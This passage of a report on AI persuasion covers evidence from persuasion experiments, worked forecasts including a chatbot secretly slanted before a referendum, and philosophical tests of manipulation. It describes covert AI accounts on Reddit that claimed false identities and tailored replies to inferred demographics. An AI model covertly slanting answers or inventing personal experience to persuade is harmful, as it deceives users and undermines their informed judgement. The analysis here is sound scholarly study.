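The nudge average includes people who threw the letter away, but Kalla and Broockman's effects apply only to people the campaign reached. If half the recipients read their letter, the nudge effect on readers would be 2.8 points, about 20 times the effect of campaign contact close to a general election. The Facebook figure needs a different adjustment. Allcott and colleagues count a vote for one candidate as 1 and a vote for the other as −1, so a person who switches sides changes the total by 2. Halving their estimate of 0.020 net votes per person gives the 1.0 point in the table.

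What a message asks for seems to matter more than whether it comes as a letter or a conversation. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers from Working America had no detectable effect on which presidential candidate people chose. In a separate experiment in the same state and election, they raised turnout by nearly 2 percentage points, which is close to the average effect in the nudge trials.

A forecast about turnout, enrolment or donations from supporters should therefore start from nudges. A forecast about votes should start near zero for a general election and at about 3 points among the people reached for a ballot measure. All these averages come from human persuaders, so the forecaster can adjust them for AI. In the contests run by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI changed opinions nearly twice as much as professional canvassers did. Doubling the averages gives about 6 points for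 a ballot measure but only about a quarter of a point for a general election.

### The case for much stronger AI persuasion

Future systems may do much better than that. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought, assesses a wider range of skills than the experiments do, including building relationships, attracting attention and shaping what whole groups believe. Linch guesses that AI is currently better at persuasion in this broader sense than a typical person but not as good as a typical professional.

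The experiments alone would suggest a higher rating. Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to achieve in the world, but that is weak evidence about how persuasive AI can be, since few people may have tried hard to use it this way yet.

Linch also suggests that experiments understate AI's abilities, partly because researchers must follow ethical rules. OpenAI's raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Researchers in Zurich later ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum without telling its users, and those accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile. Some posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The 78th percentile is based on ratings and the 98th on changed minds, so the gap doesn't show how much the deception helped. The forum's users had also asked for counterarguments,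 unlike most targets of persuasion.

In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that a capable AI could be extremely persuasive without deceiving anyone, because the easiest way to persuade people is to find an action that benefits them and show them the evidence. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades. Senators got seats they preferred, and Johnson gained influence over them even though many of them disliked him. An AI that knew what millions of people wanted could find far more deals of this kind. Binder regards the persuasion possible through such deals as a lower bound on how persuasive AI could be, since an AI could also manipulate people.

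The essay offers no measurements, and one result from the nudge trials fits its argument poorly. Messages about the Earned Income Tax Credit offered people a real benefit, yet none detectably increased claims. People have to notice an offer, trust it and complete the paperwork. An AI could help with the paperwork, as the property tax chatbot did, but only 1.4% of the households that researchers wrote to took part in that trial. Binder's argument also applies better to actions than to opinions, because few people gain anything from agreeing with a chatbot about immigration.

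Competition could limit how much any one AI gains, just as it forces rival traders to offer better prices, but Binder doubts that the competition would stay even. A smarter AI might find better deals and use the resulting money and influence to improve its position, so a small lead could grow until one AI dominated.

There is more direct evidence that training makes AI more persuasive. Further training after the initial stage produced some of the largest gains in the British experiments, and AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests it may matter more than model size in future. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) showed 835 people texts on ten political issues. Training a small model on persuasive arguments increased its effect by 0.30 standard deviations, and a further stage of training added only 0.03.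 With about 167 people in each group, each gain has a standard error of roughly 0.11. The first gain is fairly convincing but perhaps overestimated, and the true value of the second could be as high as 0.2.

Campaigns already use experiments to improve their persuasion. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) found that it is hard to predict which advertisements will work and that experiments help campaigns choose. Working America used early experiments to find groups of voters who were easier to persuade. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that this gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race in one state. The figure seems to be the change in the margin between the candidates, which would make it about 2.8 points of vote share. That is a large gain on an effect of about zero, though the estimate comes partly from a non-randomised comparison.

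An AI system could run such tests across millions of conversations, provided its owner could see what people did afterwards. That is easy for purchases and signatures but much harder for votes, which are secret, so AI may improve faster at selling things than at winning elections.

Newer models also seem to be more persuasive, although the evidence is thin. Grok 4 was the only model in both experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le. On the minimum wage, the other three companies' models beat it by an average of 1.2 points in August 2025, and their successors beat it by 4.2 points in November. On immigration, the lead grew from 2.0 points to 4.8. That suggests a gain of about 3 points from one generation of models to the next. But the second experiment had different participants, and the models in it always argued against participants' existing views. Chance could also explain part of the change.

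### Whether people would listen

Better arguments only help if people read them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms for people to talk with a chatbot and offered them $1 each. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages, the same as the reply rate to the AI texts in Wisconsin. The researchers calculate that reaching half of all American adults this way would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

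Their estimate that winning a vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, against $100 with traditional advertising, also favors chatbots more than it appears to. They assumed that the chatbot's whole effect in the survey would persist in ordinary life, but that only 1% of the video's effect would. The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts whom the researchers asked about video advertisements that viewers can't skip. The median guess was 14%, which would cut the cost of advertising to about $7 per vote. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14% of its size in the survey, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530 per vote.

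The Facebook study suggests that 14% is too high for a general election. It found that 55 extra advertisements changed vote share by about 1 point, or 0.02 points each. The 1% assumption implies 0.05 points per advertisement, and the 14% assumption implies 0.7. If advertisements lose nearly all their effect outside surveys, a chatbot probably loses much of its effect too, even though someone typing replies is paying more attention than someone watching a video advertisement.

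Companies that run AI assistants and companions (chatbots designed for friendship or romance) don't have to buy attention in this way. Chen, Kalla and colleagues cite an estimate that 121 million people a day were already using the main chatbots in March 2025. Binder adds that people would tell a helpful AI more about what they want, which would give it more chances to persuade them.

However, people who pay attention to a chatbot when they want a recipe or a work email don't necessarily pay the same attention to its political arguments. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, people used the chatbot regularly, but its hidden arguments moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations.

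Trust might change this over a longer period. Chen, Kalla and colleagues think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form one-sided relationships with them, but they tested only single conversations. The effect did not grow over the eight weeks, which is evidence against a rapid build-up of influence. But that chatbot did not try to form a relationship, so the result is weak evidence about a companion that someone has confided in for a year. A forecaster should treat persuasion through long-term trust as a separate scenario with its own probability, because raising the estimate for every chatbot would apply an untested effect to millions of people who use chatbots only for tasks such as writing email.

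## Putting a forecast together, with worked examples

A forecaster who has chosen a reference class still has to turn it into a number, and most people's forecasts are too high. The best protection is to start with the average result in the class and write down every adjustment so that someone else can check it.

### How well people forecast experiments

The 237 people whose predictions DellaVigna and Linos collected also forecast the average effect in trials published in academic journals. They knew from the survey that about 17% of people in the units' control groups took the requested action. The table shows their median predictions in percentage points.

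| Forecasters | Nudge units | Academic journals |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone surveyed | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Academic researchers | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Nudge-unit staff | 1.95 | 3.3 |
| **Actual average** | **1.4** | **8.7** |

People with experience of running trials made more accurate forecasts. Those who had never run a field experiment predicted an effect of 5.0 points for the nudge units' trials, while researchers who had run at least five predicted 3.5. But the nudge-unit staff's predictions for the trials published in journals were far too low. They seem to have known the usual result in their own work rather than being good at forecasting in general.

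Each person also predicted the effects of three real nudges, drawn from a set of 14. The best-fitting line was

median prediction = 2.7 + 0.38 × true effect.

So people expected nearly 3 points from a nudge that did nothing, and when one nudge was 5 points more effective than another, they predicted a difference of only 1.9 points. With 14 nudges, even that weak relationship could be due to chance. Experienced forecasters were about as bad at telling which nudges worked better.

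A much larger set of predictions comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post studies before the results are known. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed its first 100 projects, which drew 53,298 forecasts. According to the platform, more than 4,700 people took part. Results were available for 66 projects. People overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics did slightly better than other people. Expertise in a study's subject didn't help, and more confident people were less accurate.

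*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists' predictions were never consistently better than those of simple rules and models, and were often worse. The scientists overestimated how well interventions work and how often published psychology findings replicate.

These results suggest that a forecaster should start from the average for the most similar past cases, ask several people for independent estimates, and move only part of the way from that average towards their estimates. DellaVigna and Vivalt also recommend shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to people with a good record.

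### Asking a language model

Language models now forecast experiments well enough to be worth consulting. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the registered plans of recent studies and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The models had no web access, and the results came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers.

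| Forecast | Median error (SD) | Average error (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 |

The model overstated effects only slightly. When its forecasts differed by 0.10 standard deviations, the results differed by about 0.086 on average. Vivalt also asked the models for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. The models also gave wider ranges on questions where their forecasts were further off.

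That is impressive, but not precise enough for the effects in question here. At a take-up rate of 17%, an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 2 percentage points, which is larger than the average nudge-unit effect. It also exceeds the 0.034 standard deviation effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion. Errors may be smaller for large trials of weak messages, because chance affects their results less. Vivalt selected studies with detailed plans, and longer plans tended to produce better forecasts, so a one-line description of a planned AI campaign will probably produce worse ones.

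Researchers have also asked models to play the participants, and then calculated the effect from the simulated answers. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-4 for 469 effects from 70 American survey experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated and real effects correlated at about 0.85 in an earlier version of that work, though the simulated effects were too large. It also describes a test by Cui and colleagues on 156 experiments in psychology and management, where the correlation was about 0.5. In that test, simulated participants produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in humans, depending on the model.

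Simulating people with a model seems to work badly for persuasion. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) tested environmental messages and chatbots on about 1,200 real people, 1,200 simulated copies of them and 1,200 invented characters. The simulated and invented people changed their views significantly, while the real ones barely changed theirs. A forecaster who wants a model's help should therefore ask it for an estimate and a range, as Vivalt did, rather than ask it to pretend to be a voter. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same persuasion experiments with the same model, so this advice rests on separate studies whose results agree.

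### The steps and the usual mistakes

1. Write down the outcome, the population, the comparison and the date. People most often leave out the comparison. The sign is that two forecasters accept the same evidence and still give answers several times apart, because one has in mind a rival message and the other has in mind silence.

2. Choose a reference class and note its average before looking closely at the case. The usual mistake is to start from the most famous study. If the starting figure is larger than most results in its class, that has probably happened.

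3. Correct for selective publication according to how many standard errors the effect is from zero. Forecasters go wrong by applying one discount to everything, including complete records such as the nudge units', which need no correction at all.

4. Multiply by reach, unless the starting figure already includes people who ignored the message. A forecast that stays the same when the audience halves has left this step out.

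5. Adjust for the strength of the message, the type of outcome and the time until it matters. Here the danger is discounting twice. If the original researchers measured votes a month after contact, their figure already includes a month of fading.

6. Allow for opposing messages. A campaign's own gain can be real while the result stays the same, because the other side gained as much. The mistake shows when the same reasoning, applied to each side, predicts that both will come out ahead.

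7. Write a range, and let it extend further in the direction where rare large effects occur. For nudges that is upwards. Ranges are too narrow if more than one result in five falls outside ranges that were meant to hold 80% of them.

8. Say in advance which finding would change the forecast, and by how much. A forecaster who skips this can explain away any result. The sign is a forecast that looks the same after two or three disappointing trials.

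9. Score the forecast when the result arrives. For an 80% range, one standard score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result missed it, and lower is better. A range of 0 to 2 points scores 2 if the result is 1, and 12 if the result is 3. A range of −5 to 10 scores 15 either way, so vagueness doesn't pay. The forecaster should also score a simple rule, such as the same range for every nudge, and use the rule if it wins.

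### Forecast 1: an AI-written reminder letter

A state agency sends 100,000 people a year a letter reminding them to renew a benefit, and half of them renew within 60 days. The agency plans to replace the letter with one written by AI. The forecast is for the change in the 60-day renewal rate, compared with the current letter.

The natural reference class is the nudge units' record. Letters averaged 2.4 points and messages about benefits and programmes averaged 0.9, so narrowing the class to letters would raise the forecast, while narrowing it to those messages would lower it. Both choices are sensible, so it is safer to keep the whole record. There is also no reason to lower the forecast to account for the existing letter, because nudges tested against an existing message did about as well as the rest.

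DellaVigna and Linos fitted two bell curves to the record. The first covers 78% of trials and centres on 0.35 points, and the second covers 22% and centres on 5.09. Within each curve, effects vary both between trials and between nudges in the same trial. Combining the two gives a spread of √(0.41² + 0.23²), or about 0.5 points, for the first curve and √(4.64² + 6.40²), or about 7.9 points, for the second. Adding up the areas under the two curves gives the forecast.

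| Quantity | Change in renewal rate | Change in renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.4 points | 1,400 |
| Middle of the distribution | 0.4 points | 400 |
| 80% range | −0.4 to 6.0 points | −400 to 6,000 |

The new letter has about a 24% chance of doing worse than the old one, and an 11% chance of gaining more than 5 points. For this one letter, the middle of the distribution is a better guide than the average.

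All of this assumes that an AI's letters are as good as a nudge unit's, which is untested. In the next table, one input changes at a time.

| Change | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 |
| The AI letter is half as effective as a nudge unit's | 0.7 |
| Chance of a high-effect case is 10% instead of 22% | 0.8 |
| Chance of a high-effect case is 43%, which matches the average for letters | 2.4 |

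The answer depends most on the chance of a high-effect case, and the agency can learn something about that chance by reading its current letter. If the deadline is hard to find or the letter directs people to the wrong form, a large gain is much more likely, as with the Belgian tax reminders. If a nudge unit rewrote the letter last year, the chance is low.

The forecast also depends on what the AI letter is compared with. If the agency would otherwise have hired a nudge unit, the AI letter's expected gain over that unit's letter is about zero. The benefit would be saved staff time, since the units' trials took nearly six months of full-time work on average, although much of that was spent running the trial.

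An AI can also write ten letters as easily as one, so another option is to test all ten and keep the best. In an ordinary case, this would add only about 0.15 points on average. With 10,000 people per letter, chance alone moves each measured renewal rate by about 0.5 points, while the letters' true effects differ by only about 0.23 points, so the top letter would lead mostly because of chance. In a high-effect case, the letters differ far more, and testing could add several points.

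The agency could check the forecast by sending the old letter to a random half of the list. Even then, the standard error would be 0.32 points and the minimum detectable effect about 0.9 points. If the true gain were 0.4 points, the trial would have about a one-in-four chance of a significant result. The forecaster should therefore score the forecast range against the estimated gain and its uncertainty, because a finding of "no significant effect" would be weak evidence about whether the forecast was right.

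### Forecast 2: a chatbot that texts a million voters

Suppose a campaign supports a ballot measure that few people have firm views on. A month before the vote, it texts a million voters, and a chatbot answers anyone who replies. The comparison is sending the same opening text without answering replies, and the outcome is votes for the measure.

Suppose the campaign texts each person more than once, so that 1.7% reply, about twice the Wisconsin rate. Suppose also that the conversation moves a net 10% of repliers to the campaign's side, a little below what the best paid experiments on policy found. The remaining inputs are rougher. Many exchanges will be short, about 40% of an effect on opinion seems to last a month, and some repliers won't vote.

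| Step | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Voters texted | – | 1,000,000 |
| Reply | 1.7% | 17,000 |
| Change their answer straight after the conversation | 10% | 1,700 |
| Allowing for short exchanges | 50% | 850 |
| Still hold the new view a month later | 40% | 340 |
| Vote | 70% | 240 |

Averaged over everyone texted, the 1,700 changed answers are an effect of 0.17 percentage points, and the 240 votes are an effect of 0.02 points. A headline reporting the chatbot's 10-point effect would be accurate but would mislead almost everyone about how much this campaign achieved.

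A chain of discounts like this can easily make the forecast too low, because each factor is partly a guess and a cautious forecaster tends to set every one low. The field experiments on campaign contact can be used as a check. In them, contact about ballot measures won about 3.2 points among the people reached, a figure that already reflects short conversations and fading effects. Applied to 17,000 repliers, it gives about 540 votes. If AI were twice as effective as human canvassers, as in the paid contests, the estimate would be about 1,100 votes.

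A reasonable central estimate lies between these results and the chain's 240. A 3-point effect on repliers' votes gives 17,000 × 0.03, or 510.

For the range, suppose there is an 80% chance that the true reply rate is within a factor of 2.4 of 1.7% (from 0.7% to 4.1%), and an 80% chance that the effect on repliers is within a factor of 3 of 3 points (from 1 to 9). Multiplying the two factors would make the range too wide, because both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together. If the errors are independent, the combined factor is

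exp √((ln 2.4)² + (ln 3)²) = 4.1.

The 80% range is about 125 to 2,100 votes (510 divided and multiplied by 4.1), or 0.01% to 0.21% of the people texted. About 60% of the uncertainty comes from the effect on people who reply, and the other 40% comes from the reply rate.

Changing the question changes the forecast more than changing either input does. In a general election between well-known candidates, doubling the effect of campaign contact gives an effect of only 0.26 points among people reached, or about 44 votes.

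The total also depends on what the campaign would otherwise do. If it would send nothing, the forecast must include the 983,000 people who see the opening text and don't answer. An effect on them of 0.05 percentage points, far too small for most experiments to detect, would add about 490 votes and nearly double the total.

None of these figures predicts the margin. If opponents run a similar programme and also win 500 votes, the expected net change is close to zero, though either side would have done worse by not running one.

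The campaign can't use the final vote to check this forecast. Even if it could see every ballot and left half of the million untexted, the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.28 points, which is above the top of the forecast range. But the campaign can check the inputs. It will know the reply rate within days. It could also give the chatbot to a random half of the people who reply, send the others a simple thank-you, and survey both groups just before the vote. It could detect an effect of about 2 points if all 17,000 answered the survey, but only effects of about 7 points or more if a tenth did, which is more realistic.

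The central estimate would fall to 150 votes if the reply rate were 0.5%, and would more than double if the survey showed a clear 7-point effect.

### Forecast 3: a chatbot that quietly favours a policy

A company's chatbot has 50 million adult users in a country of 250 million adults. For the eight weeks before a referendum, the company secretly instructs it to argue for one side whenever the subject comes up. The task is to forecast how much this changes the share of users who support that side at the end, compared with a neutral chatbot.

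The forecast starts from the shift of 0.034 standard deviations that Velez and colleagues found in their eight-week experiment. When a population is evenly split, multiplying a small shift in standard deviations by 0.4 gives the approximate change in the share on one side. The change here is 0.034 × 0.4, or 1.4 percentage points, equivalent to about 680,000 users.

That would be too high for ordinary users, whom nobody pays to chat every week or prompts with economic topics. It is better to rebuild the estimate from its parts. Among people the argument reached, the effect was 0.068 standard deviations. Without the prompts, the argument would have reached a little over a third of the paid users, and people who use a chatbot less would encounter it less often. Suppose it reaches 20%. Then the effect is

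0.20 × 0.068 × 0.4 = 0.5 percentage points,

or about 270,000 users. Across all adults it is 0.1 points. No further discount for fading is needed, because the experiment measured opinions at the end of the same eight weeks.

This effect is tiny per person, but it changes more than 150 times as many answers as the campaign's texts did in the second forecast, because people already use the company's product.

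The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Effect among users (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Effect on people reached is at the bottom of its 80% interval (0.023 SD) | 0.2 |
| Effect on people reached is at the top of its 80% interval (0.113 SD) | 0.9 |
| The argument reaches 10% of users | 0.3 |
| The argument reaches 33% of users | 0.9 |
| A further 5% ask the chatbot about the referendum and get a slanted answer | 0.9 |
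| A further 20% ask and get a slanted answer | 2.0 |

The last two rows use an assumed effect of 0.18 standard deviations for a slanted answer to a direct question, which is half the effect of the overt conversation in the same experiment. With that assumption, the forecast depends most on how many people bring up the referendum themselves. If 8% do, the slanted answers they get add as much to the total effect as all the hidden remarks. Nobody has measured the effect of slanted answers to voters' own questions over several weeks, so it could be much larger or smaller than assumed.

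A fair 80% range is 0 to 1.5 points among users, or 0 to 0.3 points across all adults. The lower end is zero because the original result was barely distinguishable from zero and some users may notice the slant. If journalists exposed it before the vote, the effect could reverse. The upper end allows for users asking direct questions and for the simple conversion being too low. That conversion would turn the overt conversation's effect of 0.36 standard deviations into 14 points, but the measured change in the vote was 21. The forecast should also include perhaps a 5% chance of an effect above 3 points, in case the company trains a model specifically to persuade or most voters consult it in the final days.

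Rival chatbots might be slanted the other way, but a forecaster shouldn't assume they will be. A company can't counter a hidden slant in a rival's chatbot if it hasn't noticed it, whereas two campaigns know they are competing.

A second experiment would change this forecast more than anything else. If an experiment the same size as the first found no effect, the average of the two would be 0.017 standard deviations, and every figure based on hidden remarks should fall by half. If a trial of slanted answers to direct questions found an effect near 0.36, the top of the range should rise to at least 3 points.

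Outsiders would struggle to score the forecast, since only the company could compare users who had the slanted chatbot with users who did not. But outsiders can test whether the chatbot is slanted by asking it the same questions every week and recording the answers. That would settle whether the forecast applies, though it would not measure the effect on voters.

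## Where legitimate nudging ends and manipulation begins

Whether influence is manipulative depends on how it works, not on how much it changes behavior. Few people would object to a clearer tax letter that raised payment by ten percentage points, but most would object to a company that secretly slanted its chatbot before a referendum, even if the slant changed hardly any votes. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about which feature of the influence matters. They variously ask whether the influencer could defend the method openly, whether it leaves people room to think, whether it exploits a weakness, whether it is hidden, and whether its arguments are sound.

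### Whether officials could defend a nudge in public

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein adopt what the philosopher John Rawls called the publicity principle, which forbids a government to choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its own citizens. One reason they give is practical: exposure would embarrass the government. They consider it more important that a government relying on methods it could not defend fails to respect its citizens, because it is treating them as tools.

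The principle applies to the policy rather than to each message. A tax authority doesn't have to explain the psychology of social norms in every letter, as long as it is ready to do so if asked.

One objection is that a government may be willing to defend something bad. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) gives the example of subliminal advertising, which would still be objectionable if a cinema chain announced it or a legislature voted for it. People who don't want to be manipulated have a complaint even if the majority approves. The natural reply is that the principle sets a minimum, ruling out whatever officials would have to hide, and that other tests must deal with what they are willing to admit. Sunstein likewise treats transparency as necessary in most cases but never sufficient.

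### Whether people had a fair chance to think

Sunstein considers an influence manipulative if it does not "sufficiently" engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. The less it engages that capacity, the more manipulative it is.

Suppose officials warn people that skipping some precaution will triple their risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The statement is true, but Sunstein counts it as mild manipulation because the officials chose the version that would frighten people most. He is more lenient about a campaign that tells people how much money they lose by wasting energy instead of how much they gain by saving it, since readers can still work out the overall effect. But he thinks it was reasonable to accuse American banks of manipulation when they used the fear of loss to sell customers expensive overdraft cover.

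Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, object that "sufficiently" is a value judgement. They argue that if the police are justified in tricking a kidnapper to free a hostage, the trick seems to have engaged the kidnapper's reasoning as much as it ought to have, and so would not count as manipulation.

Sunstein answers that "manipulation" refers to how much reflection takes place, not to whether the influence is justified. On this view, the police do manipulate the kidnapper, and they are right to. In a later reply to critics, *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity* (2016), Sunstein separates the questions of what manipulation is, what is wrong with it and when it might be justified anyway. This resolves the kidnapper case but doesn't establish how much reflection is enough, so two careful people can still apply the test to the same letter and disagree.

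### Whether the nudge exploits a flaw in reasoning

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch raised a more basic objection in 2010, arguing that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing" (quoted in Gingerich 2015). To the extent that nudges are meant to undermine that control, Hausman and Welch consider them, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty as open coercion. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that such nudges are meant to correct flawed deliberation by using the same mental mechanisms that cause the flaws. Automatic pension enrolment, for example, uses people's inertia to offset the harm that inertia would otherwise do.

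The difficulty is that people make these mistakes whether or not anyone nudges them. Every form has some option that applies when people do nothing, and every list has a first item. Hausman and Welch accept this and, according to Collins in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, hold that shaping people's choices must be permissible where it is unavoidable. Their objection still applies to avoidable influence. A pension scheme must have some default, but a chatbot can answer a question about a household budget without bringing up basic income.

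Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, defends nudging more strongly, arguing that a person can respond to a nudge and still be reasoning well. But if nudged people are still guiding themselves, a designer can rely on that ability to lead them towards the designer's own ends.

### Whether the influence is hidden

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint knows why they did it, as does someone convinced by a good argument. A manipulated person doesn't know what influenced them, so they can't take the manipulator's aims into account when deciding.

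Susser and colleagues illustrate this with friends who know that you want to drink less. Without telling you, they agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, and you stay sober that evening. The articles are true and you share the goal, but Susser and colleagues still call this manipulation because your friends secretly influenced your decision. They don't consider a frightening health warning on a cigarette packet manipulative, since any smoker can see who put it there and why. They regard a nudge as manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness, and as more worrying if it targets a particular person's weaknesses.

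Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replies that people can manipulate each other openly. In an example Klenk takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She may understand that he is trying to make her feel guilty and still cancel the trip.

Klenk's deeper objection is that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim sees through it, so whether it happened depends on how alert the victim was. In the eight-week trial of stealth persuasion, for instance, some users suspected the chatbot of bias. On a strict reading, the chatbot could have manipulated only the others, though it behaved the same way towards everyone. Klenk fears that governments using this definition would educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators.

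Susser and colleagues had anticipated the first point. They argue that someone who recognises a guilt trip either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or gives in for bad reasons. This argument is strained, because a daughter who gives in to her father is not much like someone threatened with a gun. They answer the second point better, by judging practices instead of outcomes. A strategy that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people is a manipulative practice, even if a particular target sees through it.

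Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it shows people any reasons they may have to act. This definition closely fits a chatbot like the one Hackenburg and colleagues built to send whichever reply had the highest predicted effect. Such a chatbot may give plenty of facts, but only because replies with facts have high predicted effects. The definition leaves open whether careless influence is wrong, and Klenk suspects it is often permissible, as when parents steer young children.

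### Whether the facts and reasons are sound

El-Sayed and colleagues wrote their definitions specifically for generative AI. They define rational persuasion as offering people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation as exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. An auditor can apply much of this test to the text of a conversation without knowing what the developer intended.

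Real conversations mix legitimate persuasion with manipulation, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. A fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and also shame a client about their body. The best response is to judge each technique separately, and much of their paper describes such techniques and the features of AI models that make them possible. An auditor could then accept a chatbot's evidence but object to its flattery. Judging techniques separately is harder when every statement is true but the overall impression is false.

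### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the five tests to six cases. "Yes" means the case passes the test. The AI canvasser tells people that it is an AI and which campaign it works for. The canvasser and the chatbot with a hidden agenda both use only accurate and fairly chosen arguments.

| Case | Defensible in public (Thaler and Sunstein) | Enough reflection (Sunstein) | Leaves people in control (Hausman and Welch) | Not hidden (Susser and colleagues) | Sound facts and reasons (El-Sayed and colleagues) |
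|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax letter stating a true norm | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| Tax letter exaggerating penalties | No | No | No | No | No |
| Default, such as automatic pension enrolment | Yes | Yes | Only if some default is unavoidable | Yes, if officials announce it | Unclear |
| Disclosed AI canvasser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot with a hidden agenda | No | Probably not | Unclear | No | Yes |
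| Covert Reddit accounts | No | No | No | No | No |

Sunstein discusses true norms and defaults directly, and Susser and colleagues also discuss true norms. The other verdicts come from applying the definitions, and some are disputable.

Minnesota told residents that 90% of them paid their taxes. Susser and colleagues call this "plausibly manipulative" because its purpose may have been hidden, even though the statement was true. Sunstein thinks it would stretch the word to call a truthful official manipulative, since what other people do is a normal thing to consider when making a decision. Sunstein is more convincing about tax letters, because recipients can guess why a tax office mentions other taxpayers. A message about what others do would be harder to defend if it worked mainly as a veiled threat.

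Sunstein defends defaults by arguing that life is impossible without them and that people reject the ones they dislike if opting out is easy. A default can also convey a recommendation, which people can think about. But it works even on people who never think about it, so it fits badly with a test based on facts and reasons.

A serious gap in El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions is that they don't require a persuader to disclose its purpose, so a secretly slanted chatbot can count as non-manipulative if its arguments are good. People discount what a campaign tells them because they know it wants their vote, and Sunstein argues that such expectations make some manipulation by advertisers and politicians tolerable. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a budget has no reason to be on guard. An argument about basic income is therefore more objectionable coming from the assistant than from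 a campaign's chatbot.

Exaggerating penalties fails every test, but a true warning can pass. The messages to Dominican firms described a real law, however alarming they were. A letter that falsely threatened prison for a debt punishable only by a fine might raise just as much money.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

The clearest failure among the six cases is the Zurich researchers' experiment with undisclosed AI accounts, which ran on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum from November 2024 to March 2025. For some replies, another model first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The system wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and an AI judge picked the best one. The researchers also instructed the models not to put ethical considerations first.

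The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts used in it, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

The moderators also released the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed all 1,532 of them.

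| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Claimed a personal identity, such as a job or background | 42.9% |
| Referred to the identity of the user or of some group | 46.1% |
| Appealed to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Appealed to outside sources | 74.8% |
| Used vivid or easily remembered examples in place of evidence | 43.8% |

The personal claims in the first row are the most damaging. An AI has no job, childhood or medical history, so every such claim was false. One comment based its argument on what the writer had supposedly seen while working in tech. Readers gave these stories weight because they thought a person had lived them.

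The other rows are weaker evidence of manipulation. References to identity include harmless mentions of teenagers or American tourists. Jaidka and Ahmed coded the text for features that can trigger biases, but didn't measure whether those features affected anyone. Human debaters use vivid examples too. The released comments also don't show which model wrote each comment or which comments used personal information.

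Users of the forum had invited counterarguments, but they expected them from people who were honest about who they were, which weakens any claim that they consented to the experiment. Sunstein holds that consent can justify manipulation, and Velez and colleagues came much closer to obtaining it, since their consent form mentioned persuasive information. Researchers can therefore study hidden persuasion without imposing it on people who never agreed to join a study.

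### Whether influence survives disclosure

If a method stops working once people know about it, its effect probably depended on concealment. Many nudges don't depend on it. People can see that a reminder is a reminder, and a simpler form works because it is easier to fill out.

Defaults are a better test of whether a nudge works only when people are unaware of it. Sunstein cites an experiment by the economist George Loewenstein and colleagues, who asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about the medical care they would want if they were too ill to say. Some people learned that the form had a default designed to influence them, and the default still affected their choices. The decisions were not binding, so this is only modest evidence about real ones, but it suggests that defaults don't depend on people being unaware of them.

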